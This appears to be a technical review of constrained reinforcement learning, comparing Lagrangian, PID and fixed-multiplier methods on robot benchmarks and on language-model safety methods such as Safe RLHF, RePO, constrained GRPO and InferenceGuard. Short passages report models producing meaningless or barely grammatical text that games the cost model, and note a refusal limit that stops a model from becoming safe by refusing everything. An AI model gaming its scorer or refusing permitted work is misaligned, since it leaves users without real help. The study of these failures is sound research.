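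These results conflict with those for Recovery RL, where constraining the action worked better than training one policy on both reward and risk. This may be because Recovery RL uses a separate policy to replace an unsafe action, while USL searches near the action first proposed. The USL test also covers only two tasks. USL's correction makes each decision take about five times as long, though the agent can still make 400 per second.

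Comparisons like this depend on how well the researchers tuned the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues set the multiplier's learning rate 30 times smaller than the actor's. Higher rates could greatly reduce performance, especially for FAC. A new method can therefore look better than a Lagrangian baseline simply because the baseline has a poor learning rate.

Finally, they tested CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on the pole task with a total cost limit of zero. All three failed to improve their policies and still incurred costs. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, likewise finds that CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods rarely avoid all violations when the limit is zero. With this limit, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can never fall, so the penalty can grow until the agent ignores the reward.

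### Twenty-five multipliers and two limits

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the chosen limit. They did 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, using OmniSafe's versions of PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a PID multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the point robot and four with speed limits.

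For each task they first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and repeated each setting ten times. They rescaled the gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight on every task. Plotting the final returns against the final costs gives an empirical frontier, which approximates the best return available at each level of cost.

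The slope of the frontier is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. On PointCircle, where the robot earns reward by circling but must stay between two walls, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton, the slope is roughly constant. For the one-legged hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

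The hopper's curve steepens again as the limit loosens, so it cannot be the true frontier if policies may randomise. Mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would do better at the limits in between. Either the policies trained with intermediate multipliers fall short of such mixtures or the estimates are noisy, and the variation between runs was large.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the ordinary multiplier update, a PID update, and a fixed multiplier taken from the earlier runs, each at two cost limits per task. The table gives the method with the highest return among those whose average cost stayed within the limit.

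| Task | Stricter limit | Best method | Looser limit | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | fixed | 25 | PID |
| PointGoal | 10 | ordinary | 25 | none met it |
| PointButton | 10 | ordinary | 25 | PID |
| PointPush | 10 | ordinary | 25 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | ordinary | 400 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | ordinary | 400 | ordinary |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | PID | 400 | fixed |
| Ant | 25 | PID | 400 | ordinary |

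The same method won at both limits only on Walker2d. The ordinary update was the most reliable, keeping the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with 9 each for PID and the fixed multiplier.

The PID result is weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and a derivative gain of zero. With an excess cost of 35, the proportional term adds only 0.0035 to the multiplier, too little to damp an oscillation. Stooke and colleagues, who reported that PID worked well, used proportional gains thousands of times larger.

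The fixed multiplier often missed its target. Its average cost was only 4.8 on PointCircle, against a limit of 25, and 506 on Ant, against a limit of 400. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to smoothing in the estimated frontier. The scalarisation fallacy is another reason to expect misses.

### What a single limit does to a ranking

Many of the differences between the update rules reflect where each one ends up on the frontier between reward and cost. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 10, the PID agent earned a reward of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5, while the ordinary agent earned 6.6 at a cost of 9.1. The PID agent took much more risk, so its higher reward does not necessarily mean it learned a better way to navigate. Spoor and colleagues found that results that missed the cost limit still tended to lie close to the frontier.

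A strict cost limit turns small differences in cost into large differences in rank. On PointGoal, where the limit was 25, the fixed, ordinary and PID multipliers all failed, with costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. If the same policies were judged against a limit of 26, the fixed multiplier would rank first with a return of 23.8, and at a limit of 31, PID would rank first with 24.7.

A method's average cost can also be within the limit when many of its runs are not. On PointButton with a limit of 25, PID performed best, with an average cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 8.4 across runs. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, almost half of the runs exceeded the limit. A designer who will deploy the policy from one run might therefore want to train with a stricter limit than the real one, a possibility that Spoor and colleagues raise.

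They recommend testing each method in both steep and flat parts of the frontier, and suggest limits for each task, such as 20 and 150 for PointCircle or 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper. None of their suggested limits is 25, which much of the literature uses, including the tests of CSPO and SGPC. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) uses a limit of 250 for a hopper, and a ranking of methods at that limit may not hold at 25.

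A ranking at one limit is useful to a designer whose real requirement is close to that limit, but it is weak evidence that one algorithm is better in general. A designer with a different requirement would learn more from the two frontiers. If one method's frontier lies above the other's everywhere, that method is better at every limit. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much cost the designer can accept.

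Spoor and colleagues compared an off-policy method, SAC-Lagrangian, with an on-policy one, PPO-Lagrangian, on the PointCircle task. They trained SAC-Lagrangian with 15 fixed multipliers, five times each, and found a worse trade-off between reward and safety than with PPO-Lagrangian. But when Liu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on three other navigation tasks, it was well ahead of the on-policy methods CPO and CUP after 3 million steps. Both results could be right if SAC-Lagrangian learns faster but PPO-Lagrangian eventually reaches a better policy. The evidence that PPO-Lagrangian eventually does better is thin, because it comes from one task with five runs per setting.

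### Discrete actions

These benchmarks cannot show how a constrained DQN compares with a constrained PPO, because their robots take continuous actions and plain Q-learning needs a finite set of actions. Limiting each control to five levels would give the point robot, which has two controls, 25 possible actions, and a DQN could handle that many. Doggo, a four-legged robot, has 12 controls, so it would have $5^{12}$ possible actions, or about 244 million.

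A constrained DQN could therefore run on the point-robot tasks, though the coarse controls might reduce its return. Problems with naturally discrete actions, such as switching power lines, setting traffic lights or routing data through a network, would make a fairer test. Kalweit and colleagues ran discrete-action experiments on motorway driving, and Chow and colleagues ran them on a grid, but neither group compared its method with a constrained PPO.

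The poor results for correcting actions in continuous control may not carry over to problems with a small set of discrete actions. USL searches for a correction only near the actor's proposal, whereas a DQN with 25 actions can check the estimated cost of every action, including those very different from the action with the highest reward. The DQN would still need accurate cost estimates, and a PPO agent would still have the advantage that it can randomise when the limit applies to average cost.

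## How are the two approaches used to constrain language models?

A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed list of tens of thousands. Its actions are therefore discrete, and researchers have constrained them with both approaches. Policy-based methods retrain the model with a penalty for harm, while value-based methods leave the model unchanged and select among the continuations it generates.

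### Text generation as a CMDP

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so nothing about the transition is random. One response is one episode. The language model is already a stochastic policy, and *LambdaPO* (2026) gives the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of the token probabilities:

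$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \,|\, x, y_{<t})$$

Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or harm, so two additional neural networks supply the reward and the cost. The reward model scores how helpful a response is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. In most methods, each model gives the complete response a single score, which the agent receives at the last token.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot's behaviour, uses only a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. This forces annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and treated harm as a constraint. Each round of their method goes like this:

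1. Sample three to six responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Ask crowdworkers to label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. Train the reward model on the first ranking, and the cost model on the second ranking and the safety labels.
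4. Train the language model on both scores with PPO-Lagrangian.

Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the model with new prompts and added the successful ones to the data.

The cost model needs the labels as well as the ranking. A ranking only determines differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit it equally well, and a cost limit would mean nothing. The training loss for a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response is

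$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The last two terms place the boundary at zero. A cost of 2 corresponds to an estimated 88% probability that the response is harmful, and a cost of −2 to 12%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Their multiplier follows

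$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C - \text{limit})$$

which keeps $\lambda$ positive but has the same uneven steps as FAC's multiplier network. A KL penalty also keeps the language model close to the version it started from, so that it does not drift into text that merely scores well.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small model far weaker than current ones. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, Beaver-v3, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its Elo ratings, which are fitted to pairwise comparisons, were 364 and 238 points higher than Alpaca's, respectively. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca.

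Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. The scalarisation fallacy may explain this, but the weights were widely spaced, so the experiment could also have missed a good one.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

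If a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and call the problem "safety compensation". It is worse for language models than in most robot tasks because the costs can be negative. With non-negative costs, a limit of zero would rule out every harmful response.

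Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) replaces each response's cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so the costs in the example become 0 and 5. P3O also ignores cost below the limit, but it applies the limit to the average cost over episodes, whereas RePO applies it to each response. In every batch, RePO trains the model on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost for harmful ones.

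The multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise, because the rectified costs are never negative. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so harmful responses always remain possible unless sampling is restricted. $\lambda$ would therefore grow forever, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The table's first column gives the percentage of each finished model's responses that the cost model scored at zero or below, and the second gives the percentage that GPT-4, a separate language model, judged safe.

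| Model | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4 (%) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| with Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| with RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| with Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| with RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared their RePO model with the published Safe RLHF model, which may differ from it in more than the rectified cost. For Llama, they trained models with both methods themselves, so the Llama results are the better test, and they show a larger advantage for RePO.

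GPT-4's judgements are more informative than the first column, because the cost model that produced that column also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order but gave them much lower safety rates. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set. Even so, it rated 28% of the responses from RePO's Alpaca model as unsafe.

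Another criticism of Safe RLHF is that the trained model might exceed even its limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the model will stay within this limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. That guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which only estimate harm.

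### Constrained GRPO

Many language models now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}$$

Replacing the reward $R$ with $R - \lambda C$ adds a constraint, but dividing by the standard deviation of this merged reward to compute advantages can cancel the multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose four responses are equally helpful, and two of them are harmful, each with a cost of 1. The standard deviation of the merged reward is $\lambda/2$, so the harmless responses have an advantage of +1 and the harmful ones −1, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 100.

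The penalty for breaking a safety limit can grow large without changing the model's behavior, so a designer cannot tell from the multiplier alone whether the limit is working. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, with one limit on the rate of harmful responses and another on the rate of refusals, so that the model cannot become safe by refusing everything. The multiplier for harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without changing the policy, and the harm rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without the limit.

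Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, find a related problem when there are several constraints. The reward and all the costs share one denominator, so raising the multiplier for one constraint also changes the weight on the reward and on the other constraints. To fix this, they standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers. In the example with four responses, a larger multiplier then penalises the harmful ones more strongly.

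This version met its constraints more closely than the alternatives and performed as well or better on a small grid, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task. None of these tasks involves harmful text, so the results are stronger evidence for the order of the calculation than for the method's ability to make a chatbot safe.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to language models that act as doctors in a simulated clinic. At each step it also blocks actions that the environment does not allow, so it constrains both the policy update and the choice of action. According to the paper, this combination is not a hard guarantee of safety.

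### Decoding with a learned value

The value-based approach keeps the model's weights fixed. The simplest version, best-of-N, samples $N$ complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. This can waste a lot of computation, because it finishes every response before rejecting any.

Judging unfinished text requires an estimate of how it will end. The words "mix the bleach with" are harmless if the next word is "water" and dangerous if it is "ammonia". Value-guided decoding trains a network to predict the final score from the text so far and uses its predictions to steer the rest. One version, controlled decoding, generates candidate blocks of several tokens and keeps those with the highest predicted value. Another, RE-Control, uses the value network to adjust the language model's internal state during generation. A third method, ARGS, chooses one token at a time by combining each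 candidate's probability with a reward model's score for the text.

These methods were designed to increase reward. A designer can add safety by subtracting a fixed multiple of the estimated cost from each candidate's score. But, as with other fixed multipliers, an extremely safe response then scores higher than a slightly less safe but much more helpful one, even if both are well within the limit.

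### InferenceGuard

InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025), instead gives each response its own budget. It adds the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and replaces the normal score with a large penalty once the budget is gone. The cost model therefore has to score unfinished text.

A critic with about 0.7 billion parameters takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. It predicts whether any budget will be left when the response is finished and how good that response will be. It is trained on five responses per prompt from the unguided model, so it predicts what would happen if the steering stopped. Like SQRL's critic, it can therefore overestimate the danger.

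In the main experiments, the search works like this:

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Give the large penalty to any continuation that the critic thinks is more likely than not to exceed the budget. Score the others by their predicted quality.
3. If none passes, sample once more, avoiding the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts.
4. Keep the best quarter, and continue from those until the responses are complete.

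ARGS cannot use a budget this way because it follows only one path. The budget does not affect ARGS's choices until the budget runs out, and by then ARGS cannot go back.

In theory, the best policy keeps each response within the budget almost surely (with probability 1) if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite and the policy's expected loss is still finite. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected loss infinite.

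This result assumes that a policy within the budget exists, that the model's internal state contains everything relevant, and that costs are never negative. Ji and colleagues often report negative average costs, so the last assumption holds only if their program clips the scores before adding them. The theorem also describes the exact optimum, whereas the program uses a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. If only 1% of the model's continuations are safe, for example, there is a 28% chance that none of 128 independent samples will be safe.

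Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-v3, the model trained with Safe RLHF, using a budget of 10 per response. The table gives the percentage of responses within the budget, the average reward, and the seconds per response.

| Decoding method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5 / 6.2 / 1.1 | 75.9 / 5.8 / 1.2 |
| ARGS with multiplier | 75.8 / 3.2 / 111 | 81.0 / 2.3 / 127 |
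| Best of 200 with multiplier | 54.2 / 5.3 / 58 | 85.8 / 6.6 / 58 |
| Best of 200 with budget | 60.1 / 7.5 / 58 | 97.8 / 9.0 / 58 |
| Beam search with budget | 58.9 / 8.3 / 39 | 97.4 / 10.3 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0 / 6.8 / 71 | 100 / 10.3 / 39 |

Beam search is the closest comparison because it also keeps several partial responses at a time and uses the same budget, but without the critic or the repeated sampling. InferenceGuard raised the share of Alpaca's responses within the budget from 59% to 91%, at some loss of reward. Because 9% still exceeded the budget, "almost surely" describes the ideal policy rather than InferenceGuard itself.

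In the best-of-200 rows, the budget worked better than the multiplier. On Alpaca, the multiplier gave a lower average cost (−0.72, against 0.67 with the budget), but fewer responses stayed within the limit and the reward was lower. Selection with the multiplier partly favored making safe responses even safer, so safety compensation also occurred during decoding.

### Training or decoding?

By this measure, guided decoding of an untrained model (91.0%) was safer than normal decoding of a trained one (75.9%), and combining training with guided decoding was safest (100%). However, the comparison favours guided decoding because the same cost model was used to guide the search and score the results, and Safe RLHF never trained Beaver to keep each response within a budget of 10. On a different set of prompts, human annotators found only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, so many of the 24%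 that exceeded the budget may not have been harmful.

Training takes a lot of compute, but only before deployment, and the finished model answers at normal speed. InferenceGuard took 30 to 65 times as long as ordinary decoding. At 70 extra seconds each, a million responses would take 810 more days on the same hardware, although newer hardware would reduce this.

The limit is much easier to change when it is imposed during decoding. A designer who wants a stricter version of Safe RLHF must retrain the language model, but with InferenceGuard the designer can set the budget for each response. InferenceGuard's critic was trained with a budget of 10, so it may predict poorly at much larger budgets. A version of the search without the critic avoids this problem and still kept 88% of Alpaca's responses within the budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also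 trades off reward and cost during decoding and leaves the language model frozen.

However, the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the search, just as a robot is no longer protected if someone removes its shield. A trained model keeps its safer behaviour without an extra program.

Both approaches depend on the cost model. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 86% of test responses correctly. If it also misses 14% of harmful responses, about 18 of 128 harmful candidates would pass, and the search would return one of them. Training has the same weakness, since the language model learns to produce whatever gets a low cost score. Peng and colleagues had to choose the scale of their two objectives carefully to stop their models from producing meaningless text that scored well.

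Responses can score well on cost and still be poor answers. When Ji and colleagues steered Beaver-v3 using ARGS and the cost model but no reward model, 98.4% of responses met the budget, but the average reward fell to 0.01. Many of the answers were short, and the published examples are barely grammatical. Ji and colleagues have not shown that their guarantee holds against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and leave this to later work.
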